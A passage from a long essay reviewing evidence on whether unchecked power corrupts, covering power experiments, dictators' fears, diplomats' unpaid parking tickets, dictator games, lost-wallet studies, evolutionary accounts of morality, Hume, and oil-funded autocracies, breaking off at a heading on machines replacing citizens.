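Results from such memory exercises have not always held up. In 2006 the psychologist Adam Galinsky and colleagues asked people to recall either having power or lacking it, then to draw a letter E on their own foreheads. A third of those who had recalled power drew it so that it looked right to themselves and backwards to everyone else, compared with 12% of the others. Galinsky took this as a sign that power makes people worse at seeing things from another person's point of view. *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Galinsky Et Al. (2006) Experiment 1* (Calin-Jageman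 and Kasprzyk, 2017) repeated the exercise and got mixed results that were consistent with no effect. A larger project, *Many Labs 3* (Ebersole, Atherton and colleagues, 2016), also tested the link between power and perspective-taking. FORRT's register of replications lists that attempt as a failure in its entry *Power and Perspectives Not Taken*.

Zhu, He and Sun (2024), in *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior*, combined 106 results from 14,871 people and found no significant overall effect of power on helping. Power raised helping by 0.75 standard deviations when other people could see what participants did, but lowered it by 0.37 when nobody could, with a margin of error that just included zero. Powerful people who help only when somebody is watching are acting out of concern for their reputation, so their generosity is weak evidence of their character.

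Zhu and colleagues based that pattern on only ten results for visible behaviour and 13 for hidden behaviour. Two of the experiments on visible behaviour seem to appear twice, once from a thesis and once from a journal article with the same numbers of participants. In *Elevated Power Promotes Prosocial Behavior More Than Elevated Status*, Hadar, Simchon and colleagues (2025) found that people in powerful roles were more willing than people in respected ones to help others at a cost to their own reputation, which doesn't fit the pattern. In a smaller study of 150 people, those who felt more powerful also gave more away anonymously.

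Surveys and experiments together link power more clearly to bad behaviour than to a lack of helping. *Approach-Inhibition Theory of Power* (Wei and Jiao, 2024), which covers 154 papers, found a correlation of 0.19 between power and competitive, dishonest, aggressive or self-serving acts, compared with −0.07 between power and helping. Power therefore accounts for about 4% of the differences between people in how much they behave badly in these ways. Many of the studies compared people who already had power with people who didn't, so part of even this small effect may reflect the kind of people who gain power. *Power corrupts, but control doesn’t* adds that antisocial tendencies are associated with power over other people, not with control over one's own life.

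One good test on real politicians is a 2016 study by Daniel Enemark and colleagues, in which Zambian politicians who had narrowly won or lost an election played games for money. All had sought office, and luck largely decided who got it. The winners were more inclined to return favours, so holding office had apparently changed how they behaved. This change could be good or bad, because a politician who returns favours may be a reliable ally, corrupt, or both.

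### Frightened rulers

Rulers may also be cruel because they feel unsafe. The economist Ronald Wintrobe called their problem the dictator's dilemma in *The Political Economy of Dictatorship* (1998). A dictator who punishes criticism stops hearing any, so he can no longer tell which supporters are loyal and which are only afraid of him.

Suppose 60 of a ruler's 100 officers are loyal. While he rules mildly, 30 of the 40 disloyal officers complain openly. The other ten join the 60 loyal ones in praising him, so about 86% of those who praise him mean it. Then he starts to jail his critics, and all 100 officers praise him. Now only 60% mean it, and he doesn't know which 60. He has the same trouble judging his officers as an outsider has in judging a ruler who needs support, because in both cases the person being judged benefits from behaving well, whether sincere or not. Wintrobe thought dictators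 would respond by overpaying some supporters to keep them loyal. They may also become harsher, which hides the remaining enemies even better.

Dictators have good reason to fear the people around them. The political scientist Milan Svolik counted 303 dictators who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008, and insiders removed about two-thirds of them. Misplaced trust is dangerous too. *notes on the psychology of power*, a digest on LessWrong, describes five studies in which powerful people were more likely to imagine that others were on their side, and those who did so tended to lose their power.

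In a 2007 review of the research, the political scientist Christian Davenport found that governments almost always respond to challenges with repression. Laure Bokobza and colleagues later found that autocrats purged more of their ministers after failed coups. But in 2017 Jun Koga Sudduth showed that dictators tend to purge their rivals when a coup is temporarily unlikely, for instance just after taking power. A purge can provoke a coup, so a frightened ruler may put off a purge until he is strong enough to risk it. Making him safer could therefore increase the killing at first and reduce it only once he has no rivals left to fear.

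Some secure rulers also go on killing. By 1937 Stalin had no open rival in the Soviet Communist Party, yet his secret police executed about 680,000 people in that year and the next. Historians disagree about whether he feared traitors in a coming war. If he did, he felt insecure even though his position was secure. Fear explains Leopold's rule in the Congo less well, because the villagers his agents killed were no danger to him.

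Experiments suggest that feeling threatened makes some powerful people treat others worse. Nathanael Fast, Nir Halevy and Adam Galinsky gave students roles that varied in power and status (respect from others), then let them choose tasks for a partner. Students with power and low status chose the most demeaning tasks. According to Chief Learning Officer's *Power Corrupts, Especially When It Lacks Status, New Study Shows*, the researchers had reasoned that low status feels threatening and that power frees people to act on that feeling. *Lacking status hinders prosocial behavior among the powerful* reports a similar experiment with 142 people, in which low status reduced helping only among those with power. In 2009 Fast and Serena Chen had found that powerful people who felt incompetent were more aggressive, and that boosting their sense of self-worth removed the difference.

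However, leaders can behave badly even when they are secure. In Bendahan and colleagues' experiment, leaders were anonymous and their followers could do nothing to them, yet about 39% of even those with the least power acted selfishly.

### People who did not fight for power

An observer can set selection aside by studying people who got power without seeking it. Hereditary monarchs are the largest such group, but many of them were in danger. The criminologist Manuel Eisner studied 1,513 European monarchs who reigned between 600 and 1800 and found that about 15% were murdered. Hereditary monarchs also grew up expecting to rule, so any corruption by power could have begun in childhood. The study of inbred kings measured their ability, which is little evidence of their kindness.

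The Ottoman sultans suggest how much fear mattered. For a long time any son of a sultan could succeed him, which made every brother a potential rival. When Mehmed III took the throne in 1595, he had his 19 brothers strangled. His son Ahmed I let a brother live in 1603, and the dynasty gradually began to pass the throne to its oldest male and to confine the other princes in the palace. Sultans still killed some brothers, but less often. Mehmed's brothers threatened him more than later sultans' brothers threatened them, so he need not have been crueller than his successors.

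Andrej Kokkonen and Anders Sundell showed in 2014 that kings were less likely to lose their thrones in countries where the eldest son inherited. A next step would be to test whether these kings also killed fewer people, which would show whether security makes rulers who gained power by birth milder.

Classical Athens filled most of its offices by lot, so ambitious men could not campaign for them. Ambition still played some part, because citizens generally had to put their names forward. These officials were in little danger from rivals, but they served for a year, usually with colleagues, and had to account for their conduct afterwards. Their record therefore shows that people chosen by lot can do a job under close supervision, but it gives almost no evidence of how they would have used unchecked power.

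An experiment suggests that the way people get power affects how they use it. In 2020 Joël Berger and colleagues compared leaders who had won their position in a competition with leaders who owed it partly to a lottery. Overconfident leaders behaved more selfishly if they had won the competition than if a lottery had helped choose them. Winning may have persuaded them that they deserved more. If so, contests for power could make people worse rulers as well as attract bad people.

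Experiments that give power to participants at random separate the two explanations most cleanly, because the participants did not seek it. They are also safe, and often nobody can punish them. But most are students who hold power for about an hour and can do nothing worse than take some money. No experiment can reproduce the effects of controlling a country for twenty years.

Jigme Singye Wangchuck of Bhutan inherited the throne in 1972, aged 16, with close to absolute power. In 1998 he handed the daily running of the government to ministers and gave the national assembly the power to remove the king by vote. He then pressed for elections that many of his subjects did not want, and abdicated in December 2006, about a year before the first of them. Few self-interested kings would have given up power this way, so it is good evidence of his character. Yet in the early 1990s his government had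 driven out around 100,000 Nepali-speaking people. Bhutan's rulers had seen India absorb the neighbouring kingdom of Sikkim in 1975, after unrest among its Nepali-speaking majority, and feared that the same could happen to Bhutan.

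## Testing what people do when nobody can punish them

Rulers make poor test subjects because there have been few of them and nearly all had somebody to fear. Many more ordinary people can cheat or keep what isn't theirs without being punished, and researchers can count how many do.

### Diplomats who could ignore parking fines

Diplomats at the United Nations in New York have immunity from prosecution. Until late 2002, the city could ticket their cars for parking violations but had no way to make them pay. Between November 1997 and the end of 2002, they left more than 150,000 tickets unpaid, with fines of over $18 million. *Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement* (Fisman and Miguel, 2007) used these tickets to compare officials from 149 countries. The officials did similar work in the same part of the city, and none of them faced a penalty for leaving tickets unpaid.

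| Country | Unpaid tickets per diplomat per year, before the city could enforce | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Kuwait | 249.4 | 0.15 |
| Egypt | 141.4 | 0.33 |
| Nigeria | 59.4 | 0.44 |
| Italy | 14.8 | 0.80 |
| Colombia | 0 | 0 |
| Norway | 0 | 0 |

Diplomats from countries with a reputation for corruption left more tickets unpaid. Fisman and Miguel estimated that moving from Nigeria's corruption rating to Norway's would cut unpaid tickets by about 80%. A country's wealth did not explain the pattern. It also held for tickets issued late at night and far from the UN, when the driver was probably not working.

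The link is weaker than the 80% figure suggests. Kuwait had a fairly good corruption rating but the worst parking record, while Colombia had a poor rating and a perfect record. The simple correlation between a country's corruption ranking and its tickets per diplomat had a magnitude of only 0.18, so the ranking accounts for about 3% of the variation in tickets between countries.

In the autumn of 2002 New York gained the power to take away the diplomatic plates of cars with several unpaid tickets, and unpaid violations fell by about 98%. Fisman and Miguel found that the fall was still well over 90% when they counted paid tickets too, so diplomats had not simply started paying. Before the change, the city's penalties could not explain why Egyptians and Norwegians parked so differently, so something they brought from home must have mattered. After it, even the worst offenders parked legally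 almost all the time. Both values and incentives affected how diplomats parked, but the incentive had the larger effect.

The diplomats may have been guided by something other than character in the strict sense, since a Norwegian might have feared embarrassment or a reprimand in Oslo. Fisman and Miguel found little sign of this. A search of 504 European news outlets turned up only 25 stories on the subject, and diplomats who collected tickets early in their posting did not leave New York any sooner. Countries that received American economic aid left only about half as many tickets unpaid as other countries did. Fisman and Miguel take this as a sign of goodwill, but dependence could also explain it, because a country that relies partly on American money has a reason not to annoy Americans.

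Unpaid tickets also became more frequent the longer a diplomat stayed in the city. The proportional rise was steepest among diplomats from the least corrupt countries, though they started from very few. Immunity may have weakened their scruples, or they may just have learned that nobody was punished for ignoring a ticket. This difference in the rise between countries was no longer statistically significant when Fisman and Miguel compared each diplomat only with himself.

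### Giving money to a stranger

In the dictator game, an experimenter gives one person, the dictator, some money and asks how much of it he would like to pass to a stranger, who has no say. The two never learn each other's names, so a dictator who gives nothing need not fear revenge. In 2011 the legal scholar Christoph Engel combined the results of more than a hundred papers on the game. On average, dictators gave away about 28% of the money. About 36% gave nothing, 17% gave exactly half and 5% gave everything.

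These results suggest that most people are somewhat generous even when nobody makes them share, though the experimenter can usually see who gave what, and a student may not want to look greedy. In *Preferences, Property Rights and Anonymity in Bargaining Games*, Hoffman, McCabe and colleagues (1991) designed a "double blind" version that hid each dictator's choice from the experimenter. Most envelopes contained ten one-dollar bills and ten blank slips, but a few contained only blank slips. Each dictator took an envelope to the back of the room, opened it inside a large cardboard box and removed ten pieces of paper. All the envelopes then felt equally thick, and a stranger who received only blank paper couldn't tell whether the dictator had kept the money or never had any. Of the 36 dictators who had money to give, two-thirds gave nothing and 84% gave a dollar or less. Two gave half, and one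 gave nine dollars.

Even then, some dictators may share because they were given the money. Cherry, Shogren and Frykblom (2002), in *Hardnose the Dictator*, note that people in one earlier anonymous game still shared in about 40% of cases. When they made dictators earn the money in a quiz and kept their choices secret, about 95% gave nothing.

The game's rules suggest that the dictator ought to give, since giving is the only thing he can do. In *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games* (2007), List gave each person $5 and the dictator an extra $5 to divide, but let some dictators take money from the other person instead of giving it.

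| What the dictator could do | Share who gave something | Average amount given |
|---|---|---|
| Give up to $5 | 71% | $1.33 |
| Give up to $5 or take $1 | 35% | $0.33 |
| Give or take up to $5 | 10% | −$2.48 |
| Give or take up to $5, when both people had earned their money | 6% | −$1.00 |

The option to take a dollar halved the number of people who gave, which should not have happened if the 71% had given because they wanted the other person to have more. Engel's analysis found no significant effect of allowing people to take. But according to FORRT's *Dictator games*, Le Zhang and Andreas Ortmann (2014) traced that result to how he had coded a few experiments, and found a large effect when they corrected the coding.

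Other dictators give only because they cannot avoid knowing how their choice affects someone else. In *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, Dana, Weber and Kuang (2006) let dictators choose between $6 and $5 for themselves. When dictators could see that the extra dollar would cost the other person $4, 74% gave it up. In a second version, the greedy choice was equally likely to help or harm the other person, and dictators could find out which by clicking a button, but many didn't. Among those whose greedy choice did harm, only 37% gave up the extra dollar. Dana and colleagues concluded that many people behave fairly mainly because they dislike appearing unfair, to themselves or to others.

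Larson and Capra (2009) repeated the experiment with complete anonymity, and fair choices fell from 78% to 22%, though they had only 27 dictators. Willful ignorance is well established. *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) covers 14 studies with 3,332 people, 45% of whom avoided learning how their choice would affect someone else. The figure ranged from 16% to 73%, and in one experiment it dropped sharply when people had to act to stay ignorant rather than to find out. Some participants may have been inattentive rather than evasive.

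Rulers can avoid learning about the effects of their choices much more easily than students in an experiment can. A student playing the dictator in the laboratory has to leave unpressed a button that would show how the choice affects the other player, while Leopold II could avoid seeing what happened in the Congo by staying in Europe. If many people are kind mainly when they have to look at the results, a ruler who gives orders from a distance may act cruelly even if he would never hurt anyone himself.

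All these people knew they were in an experiment. *Are All Dictator Game Results Artifacts?* (Winking and Mizer, 2013) describes a test on people at Las Vegas bus stops who did not know they were being studied. One actor stood nearby talking on the phone. Another approached someone waiting alone, said he was late for a ride to the airport and had no time to cash his $20 in casino chips, and gave them to the person. In half the cases he added that the person could split them with the man on the phone. None of the 60 people gave that man any chips. If 5% of people were inclined to share in this situation, the chance that none of 60 would do so would be less than one in twenty. People at the same bus stops who had agreed to take part in a study did give some of their chips away.

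In *From the Lab to the Field*, Stoop (2012) used envelopes to study people who did not know they were in an experiment, and found a large amount of pro-social behaviour. He, James Andreoni and Nikos Nikiforakis later delivered letters to the wrong homes in a Dutch city. Rich households were considerably more likely than poor ones to send the letters on, so people who need less from others are not always less considerate.

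### Keeping what belongs to somebody else

People also take much less when the money clearly has an owner. In the last version of List's experiment, where both people had spent half an hour sorting letters for their pay, 66% of dictators neither gave nor took anything, and only 13 of 47 took money. Among dictators who had earned nothing, at least half took $4.50 or more of the other person's $5.

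The largest test of this kind used lost wallets. In "Civic Honesty Around the Globe" (2019), the economist Alain Cohn and colleagues reported on 17,303 wallets in 355 cities in 40 countries. Research assistants went to the front desks of banks, hotels, museums and police stations, said they had found a wallet in the street, asked an employee to deal with it, and left. Each wallet was a clear plastic case containing a shopping list and business cards with the supposed owner's email address. The researchers then counted how many employees wrote to the owner.

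Employees reported 40% of the wallets with no money and 51% of those with about $13 in local currency. In Britain, Poland and the United States, Cohn and colleagues also tried wallets with about $94, and employees reported 72% of them. A self-interested employee would be less likely to report a wallet with more money in it. Neither the public nor a group of economists predicted that employees would report larger sums more often. Employees were also more likely to report a wallet if it contained a key, which is valuable only to the owner. Cohn and colleagues concluded that people care about the owner and also hate to think of themselves as thieves, and that keeping $94 feels more like theft than keeping $13.

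The main criticism is that employees who don't email a wallet's owner haven't necessarily stolen it. China had one of the lowest reporting rates in the study, so in 2023 a team of Chinese researchers repeated the experiment there and sent people back to ask for the wallets. Employees had emailed only about 27% of the owners but had kept about 78% of the wallets safe, often waiting for someone to collect them. The rankings of countries therefore partly reflect how people use email at work. This criticism applies less to the finding about larger sums, because that finding comes from comparisons within each country.

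The employees were not completely safe from punishment either. A stranger had seen them accept the wallet, and looking after lost property was arguably part of their job. Cohn and colleagues found no sign that cameras or nearby coworkers made employees more honest, but a wallet lying on an empty street would be a better test.

Private dice rolls, like those in the Indian and Danish experiments on honesty, come closer to removing the threat of punishment, because researchers can detect lying in a group but can't tell whether a particular person lied. In 2019 Johannes Abeler, Daniele Nosenzo and Collin Raymond combined 90 such studies with more than 44,000 participants and found that people gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying.

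These findings are consistent if most people feel little duty to share a windfall but feel bound not to steal or lie. For the subjects of an unchecked ruler, the duty not to steal or lie matters more, since robbing people is closer to keeping a wallet than to refusing to share a windfall. However, a ruler can often decide what belongs to whom. In 1885 Leopold's government declared all "vacant" land in the Congo to be state property, so his agents could treat villagers who gathered rubber for themselves as thieves. Rulers also face far higher stakes than people in any of these studies. A 2019 analysis by Andrea Larney, Amanda Rotella and Pat Barclay found that people dividing money in dictator games gave away a slightly smaller share as the sums grew.

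### Where the restraint comes from

Evolutionary theories of morality share the premise that good behavior once benefited the people who practiced it. They differ on what the benefit was, and therefore on what might happen when it disappears.

The biologist Robert Trivers proposed the theory of reciprocal altruism in 1971. Natural selection can favour helping someone who isn't a relative if that person is likely to return the help. If helping costs *c*, getting help in return is worth *b*, and the chance of getting it is *p*, then helping pays on average when

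*p* × *b* > *c*

If helping someone loses the helper 1 and a returned favor gains the helper 5, the helper benefits on average only if the chance of return is more than one in five. Trivers argued that sympathy, gratitude, guilt and anger at cheats evolved to manage these exchanges. When the other person can never return the favor, helping always leaves the helper worse off.

The same formula can explain why people are kind to someone they expect never to see again. If being kind loses a person 1 point and a lasting partnership gains them 10, kindness is worthwhile on average unless they are more than 90% sure they won't meet the other person again. Our ancestors could rarely be so sure. In 2011 Andrew Delton and colleagues simulated the evolution of creatures that had to guess whether they would meet again. The creatures evolved to cooperate even when the evidence suggested they would not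 meet again.

In "A Mutualistic Approach to Morality" (2013), Nicolas Baumard, Jean-Baptiste André and Dan Sperber put more weight on competition to be chosen as a partner. If two equally good hunters catch ten kilos of meat together and one demands seven, the other leaves, provided he can easily find a new partner and get five. Over many generations, people lost their partners if they took too much and went hungry if they accepted too little, so a taste for fair division spread.

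This also explains honesty in private. Someone who is fair only when it pays must always judge correctly whether anybody will find out. A single mistake can ruin his reputation, so being fair may be the most efficient way to seem fair. But the argument depends on the weaker party being able to leave and the stronger one needing a partner. A slave, for example, cannot go to another master for better terms.

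The anthropologist Christopher Boehm argued in *Hierarchy in the Forest* (1999) that nomadic hunter-gatherers stay equal by punishing men who try to dominate the others. They mock a man who boasts and ignore one who gives orders. If he persists, they may drive him out or kill him. In one of the best-known examples, the !Kung of southern Africa told Richard Lee during his fieldwork about /Twi, a violent man who had killed several people. The whole community eventually joined in killing him, the men with poisoned arrows and then men and women together with spears. In *Moral Origins* (2012) Boehm argued that thousands of generations of such punishment favoured people who could control themselves, and so gave us a conscience.

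Boehm thought humans still had the urge to dominate and that the group only held it down. On his account, conscience is partly a way to avoid getting killed, and despots reappeared once societies grew too large for ordinary people to gang up on a bully.

People also learn rules of conduct from those around them and keep following those rules when nobody is watching. Simon Gächter and Jonathan Schulz (2016) ran a dice experiment with young people in 23 countries and found more lying in countries with more corruption and tax evasion. Fabbri et al. (2024) cite experiments in which people respected other people's property without enforcement, and suggest that property law may work both by punishing theft and by teaching people to value ownership. If so, some of what looks like character is a lasting effect of earlier enforcement. The diplomats' behaviour fits this, as the Norwegians kept their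 habits abroad, but their colleagues got more tickets over time, which may mean that habits fade without support.

### Whether a motive outlasts the need for others

Even if morality evolved because people needed each other, a person who needed nobody could still have moral motives, because a motive is distinct from the reason it evolved. People like sugar because it helped their ancestors survive, but they still like it when it is making them ill. Parents adopt children without calculating the effect on their genes. In the same way, guilt might stop a man from robbing someone who could never rob him back.

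A motive can have conditions built into it. Natural selection might have produced a person who dislikes hurting anyone, or one who dislikes hurting only people who seem potentially useful or dangerous. The two would behave identically in a small band where everyone needed everyone else. They would behave differently only when they met someone who seemed unable to help or harm them.

The second design is more likely if our ancestors were often in that position. Hardly any of them can have had absolute power over their own group, so they had little opportunity to evolve a special response to it. They must have met weak outsiders and animals much more often, and had plenty to gain by treating them differently from their own group. On this reasoning, a person who suddenly became all-powerful might stay kind to the people he already counted as his own and be ruthless to everyone else.

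People's care for strangers and pets shows that their concern extends beyond anyone who can repay it. A few people every year give a kidney to someone they have never met, and many more spend large sums on an elderly cat. This holds even though kidney donors receive admiration and pets may appeal to instincts that evolved for looking after babies.

The largest example of care for people with little power is Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade. The political scientists Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimated in 1999 that it cost the country nearly 2% of its national income every year for sixty years. Revolts by enslaved people in the Caribbean made slavery more dangerous to maintain, but they don't explain why Britain paid to stop other countries' ships. Religious conviction and domestic politics drove much of the campaign. Before it began, the same society had been a leading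 slave trader for well over a century.

The treatment of farm animals is evidence for the narrow kind of motive. People kill more than 80 billion land animals a year for food, many after short lives in cramped sheds, and pigs are probably about as intelligent as the dogs people keep as pets. Farmers can use pigs' bodies without needing their goodwill. In 2012 Brock Bastian and colleagues found that people attributed less of a mind to animals they regarded as food, and that meat-eaters who expected to eat beef or lamb soon played down the minds of cows and sheep. Their response resembles that of the students who preferred not to click the button.

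Dependence is one possible explanation, but people may also treat dogs better than pigs because they live with dogs or find them more appealing. A pet dog has no more power to retaliate than a pig, so sympathy cannot depend entirely on power.

The treatment of conquered peoples is a test of how humans treat other humans who cannot punish them. In 1835 about 900 Māori with guns landed on the Chatham Islands, east of New Zealand, where some 1,700 Moriori lived under an old law against killing. The Moriori met to discuss resistance and decided to offer peace and a share of the islands' resources. The invaders killed perhaps a sixth of them and enslaved the rest, and by 1862 only about 100 Moriori were alive. The invaders had morals, including strict obligations to their own kin and allies. They had also recently lost land in wars at home, so desperation, as well as their victims' weakness, may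 have contributed to the violence.

In 2017 Stefanie Northover and colleagues combined studies of whether pictures of eyes make people more generous, and found no reliable increase. Some early experiments had reported that people gave more in the dictator game when a pair of eyes appeared on the screen, and this was once popular evidence that people automatically become kinder when they see signs of being watched. Given the combined results, such cues may have less influence than the narrow theory suggests, though a picture is a weak substitute for a neighbour who can retaliate.

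### Hume's powerless creatures

In Section III of *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), the philosopher David Hume imagines a species of rational creatures living among us. They are so much weaker than we are, in body and mind, that they could never resist or "make us feel the effects of their resentment". Hume concludes that the laws of humanity would bind us to treat them gently, but that we would owe them no justice. They could not own property, and we could take whatever we wanted from them.

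The conclusion follows from what Hume means by justice, which is mainly rules about property and promises. He thinks these rules exist only because they are useful. People wouldn't need property if goods were unlimited, or contracts if everyone loved strangers as much as themselves. In a shipwreck or a famine, people rightly stop respecting property to survive. The rules are useful to people who can harm and help one another, because each gains if all keep them. The strong would gain nothing by agreeing to such rules with creatures who could neither hurt them nor refuse them anything.

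Hume uses "humanity" to mean a feeling of sympathy, which does not depend on a bargain or on the other side's strength. If he is right, people with unchecked power could still be kind to the weak. But the weak would lose their rights and have to rely on goodwill that the strong could withdraw at any time.

Hume says this is plainly our situation with animals. His next example shows how little protection humanity may offer. He writes that Europeans' superiority over Native Americans tempted the Europeans to imagine themselves in the same position, and made them "throw off all restraints of justice, and even of humanity". Hume thought they were wrong, since Native Americans were not creatures of that kind. But the Europeans had thrown off humanity along with justice, and his theory gave them no excuse for doing so.

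Many philosophers reject the idea that only those who can retaliate have rights. Martha Nussbaum, in *Frontiers of Justice* (2006), argues that theories built on rough equality of power fail animals and people with severe disabilities, who need justice most. If she is right, even a ruler who needs nobody owes his subjects justice, but her argument, like Socrates' answer to Glaucon, doesn't show whether he would act justly. Hume's distinction remains useful for predicting conduct even if he was wrong about duty. A person may keep a promise to a powerless creature because he values promises for their own sake, and many people seem to do something similar when they report a dice roll honestly.

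### An evolved tendency to abuse power

Yudkowsky's 2008 essay "Why Does Power Corrupt?" offered an evolutionary explanation. A man who became chief of a tribe could use his position to take more wives and give his children more of the meat, so he would leave more descendants. But nobody would help him become chief if he announced that plan, and people don't lie well enough to hide it reliably. Evolution could therefore favor young men who sincerely believe that the present chief is corrupt and that they would rule for the good of all. After they win, other instincts take over, and they betray their followers without ever having planned to.

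If Yudkowsky is right, even a perfect lie detector would be little help in choosing a ruler. A candidate could truthfully say that he meant to serve the people and still abuse them later.

Some evidence supports parts of the story. The anthropologist Laura Betzig surveyed about a hundred societies in *Despotism and Differential Reproduction* (1986) and found that the most despotic men generally had the most wives. Most of the students in Bendahan and colleagues' experiment condemned selfish leadership before they practised it.

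Boehm's work is a difficulty for the theory. If hunter-gatherers mocked, expelled or killed men who tried to dominate them, a chief who exploited his position might have left fewer descendants than one who did not. Yudkowsky's mechanism requires many generations in which men could win power through idealism and then abuse it without being punished. The despots in Betzig's survey who best fit that description ruled larger societies with farms and armies, which are recent by evolutionary standards.

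The story is also easy to invent and hard to check, and Yudkowsky acknowledges that a reader may call it a just-so story. Simpler explanations cover the same facts. For example, people may sincerely expect to resist a temptation they have never faced, and be wrong, without having any instinct designed to mislead them. Some idealists who win power do not go bad, so at most the theory describes a tendency that varies from person to person.

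The two explanations predict different results. If people simply underestimate temptation, those who receive power by lot should fall short of their own expectations as often as those who campaign for it. If Yudkowsky is right, the campaigners should be more idealistic beforehand and fall further short. An experimenter could test this by asking people how they would use power, then letting some compete for it and assigning it to others at random.

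## What happens when rulers need fewer people

Every ruler has needed some people, but some rulers have needed their subjects much less than others have. If rulers treat people well because they need them, they should treat them worse as that need shrinks. Oil is the most-studied test of this, because a government that sells oil can pay its bills without its citizens' work. Machines that could replace taxpayers, soldiers and officials would reduce rulers' need for people even further.

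### Living on oil

A rentier state lives on income such as oil revenue, so it needs little from its citizens' work or taxes. Kuwait's fuel exports, for example, were worth 46% of its economy in 1995. Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, describes several ways in which oil money could protect an autocrat. He can tax people lightly, which gives them less reason to demand a say in how he governs. He can buy support with jobs and subsidies, and stop independent groups from forming. He can also pay for a stronger army and secret police.

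A ruler with oil revenue depends less on his people if he doesn't have to tax them. The oil money also makes it easier to buy support and pay soldiers, but he still needs the supporters and soldiers.

Light taxes also give a selfish ruler less reason to make his subjects richer. If oil let Olson's stationary bandit cut his tax from 50% to 10%, his share of the gain from the first dam would fall from 150 to 30, and the dam would no longer be worth the 100 it cost him.

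Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997, allowing for income, religion, membership of the OECD (a group of mostly rich democracies) and how democratic each country had been five years earlier. In a country as reliant on oil as Angola or Kuwait, oil lowered the democracy score by about 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Exports of food and other crops had no such effect. That fits the theory, because farming employs many people and earns the state less than oil does.

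The evidence on how oil does this is thinner. The estimated effect of oil shrank by 17% when Ross controlled for how much governments relied on taxes, by 7% when he controlled for government spending, and by 6% when he controlled for military spending. These tests are crude, but they leave most of the effect unexplained. A field experiment by the political scientist Laura Paler gives better support to the tax argument. Ross (2015) reports in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* that the experiment involved 1,863 villagers in the Indonesian district of Blora, and that the "taxation" treatment led villagers to monitor their officials more closely while the "windfall" treatment did not.

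### Whether oil is really to blame

A country may be both rich in oil and badly governed because of something else in its history. Ross's own result disappeared when he compared each country only with itself over time. Haber and Menaldo (2011) built their challenge on this problem in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* They used data going back to 1800 to study 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals. As resource income rose, democracy seemed to decline in only eight of them and improve in 19, while the other 26 showed no clear pattern. They also found no harm from oil in statistical tests on a larger group of countries.

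*The Big Oil Change* (Andersen and Ross, 2014) reanalysed the same data and made two objections. The first is that democracy spread across much of the world after the mid-1970s, so an oil state that became slightly more democratic may still have fallen behind countries without oil, which are the right comparison. The second is that most of the two centuries of data are uninformative. No country produced even $100 worth of oil per person before 1918, and only four did in 1949. Foreign companies also kept much of the profit until the 1970s, when governments nationalised the industry. By one estimate, governments' share of the profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974.

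From 1940 to 1980, autocracies with and without oil became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, those without oil did so more than twice as often. When Andersen and Ross counted only countries with at least $500 of oil per person as producers, the gap was fivefold.

This timing is good evidence for the rentier argument, since oil began to hold back democracy at about the time rulers gained control of the money. But the estimated size of the effect depends heavily on its assumed start date. An extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowered democracy by one point out of 100 over five years if the effect began in 1980, and by 4.7 points if it began in 1984. And much of the later wave of democratisation took place in Eastern Europe, where the collapse of Soviet power mattered far more than a lack of oil.

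Researchers still disagree about how oil affects democracy. Ross's review cites an analysis of 29 studies that found a robust negative effect, but Brooks and Kurtz, in *Oil “Rents” and Political Development*, think researchers may be further from agreement than they were a decade or more earlier. Studies conflict on whether oil destroys democracies, but the evidence that it keeps existing autocrats in power is stronger.

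### When the oil runs down

If oil makes rulers less dependent on their citizens, losing it should make them more dependent again. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) examined 36 countries whose oil production per person had peaked and then fallen for at least ten years. Ten years after the peak, 33 of the 36 were more democratic. That count exaggerates the effect of losing oil, because many other countries were becoming more democratic too. Compared with the general trend, democracy scores in the 36 countries were about 9 points out of 100 higher after 15 years, and about 13 points higher where production peaked after 1980.

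The order of events fits the theory. Government revenue started to fall a year after oil production peaked, and over the next six or seven years protests for democracy grew and elections became more competitive. Violence by the state fell only after about ten years. Even so, these countries remained much less democratic than countries without oil. For those whose production peaked after 1980, the gap had been growing until the peak, and afterwards it only stopped growing.

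### Harder to remove, but not always less generous

Most of this research measures how democratic a country is, which is only a rough guide to how its ruler treats people. An autocrat with oil may be both harder to remove and more generous. Ross cites a study by Kevin Morrison that found autocracies with more non-tax revenue spent more on social programmes.

Such generosity need not come from goodwill. In early 2011, as uprisings spread through the Arab world, King Abdullah of Saudi Arabia promised his subjects about $130 billion in housing, wages and benefits. He apparently thought he still needed their obedience, even though he did not need their taxes.

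Fernanda Brollo and colleagues measured conduct more directly, using the same Brazilian federal audits that Ferraz and Finan had used to study mayors. When a town's transfers from the federal government rose by 10%, the corruption that auditors found rose by 10 to 12 percentage points. The candidates for mayor also became less educated. Extra transfers may therefore both tempt the people in office and change who runs for it. These mayors still faced voters and auditors, so the result shows what happens when a politician has more to steal while the formal checks stay in place.

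### Norway

Norway found its first large oil field in 1969. By 1995 its fuel exports were worth about 13% of its economy, more than twice the share in Indonesia, then a dictatorship. Norway stayed a democracy, and oil helped make it one of the richest countries in the world.

VoxEU's *Norway's wealth not just oil* attributes this to the fact that Norway was a full democracy long before it found oil. Its parliament had controlled the government since 1884, and women had voted in national elections since 1913. A politician who wanted to seize the oil money would have had to defeat courts, parties and newspapers that already existed. The state puts its oil income into a fund, now worth about $2 trillion, which the central bank manages largely independently of politicians. Governments are supposed to spend only the fund's expected return, about 3% a year.

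Norway shows that oil income alone does not explain how rulers behave, but it is weak evidence that good institutions can restrain a ruler who doesn't need people. A Norwegian prime minister still needs votes, and the government needs taxpayers because withdrawals from the country's oil fund pay for only about a quarter of its spending. Norway chose to keep that dependence on taxpayers by saving most of the oil money.

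Guyana, which began pumping oil in 2019, is a newer and weaker test. Swenson and Schmoll find in *Ballots over Barrels* that oil has not fundamentally transformed Guyana's politics. They trace the threats to its democracy to winner-take-all elections in an ethnically divided country and to politicians' weak commitment to democratic norms. A few years of oil money may be too short a period to show an effect, since autocrats elsewhere seem to have benefited most from high revenues that lasted.

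### Machines in place of citizens

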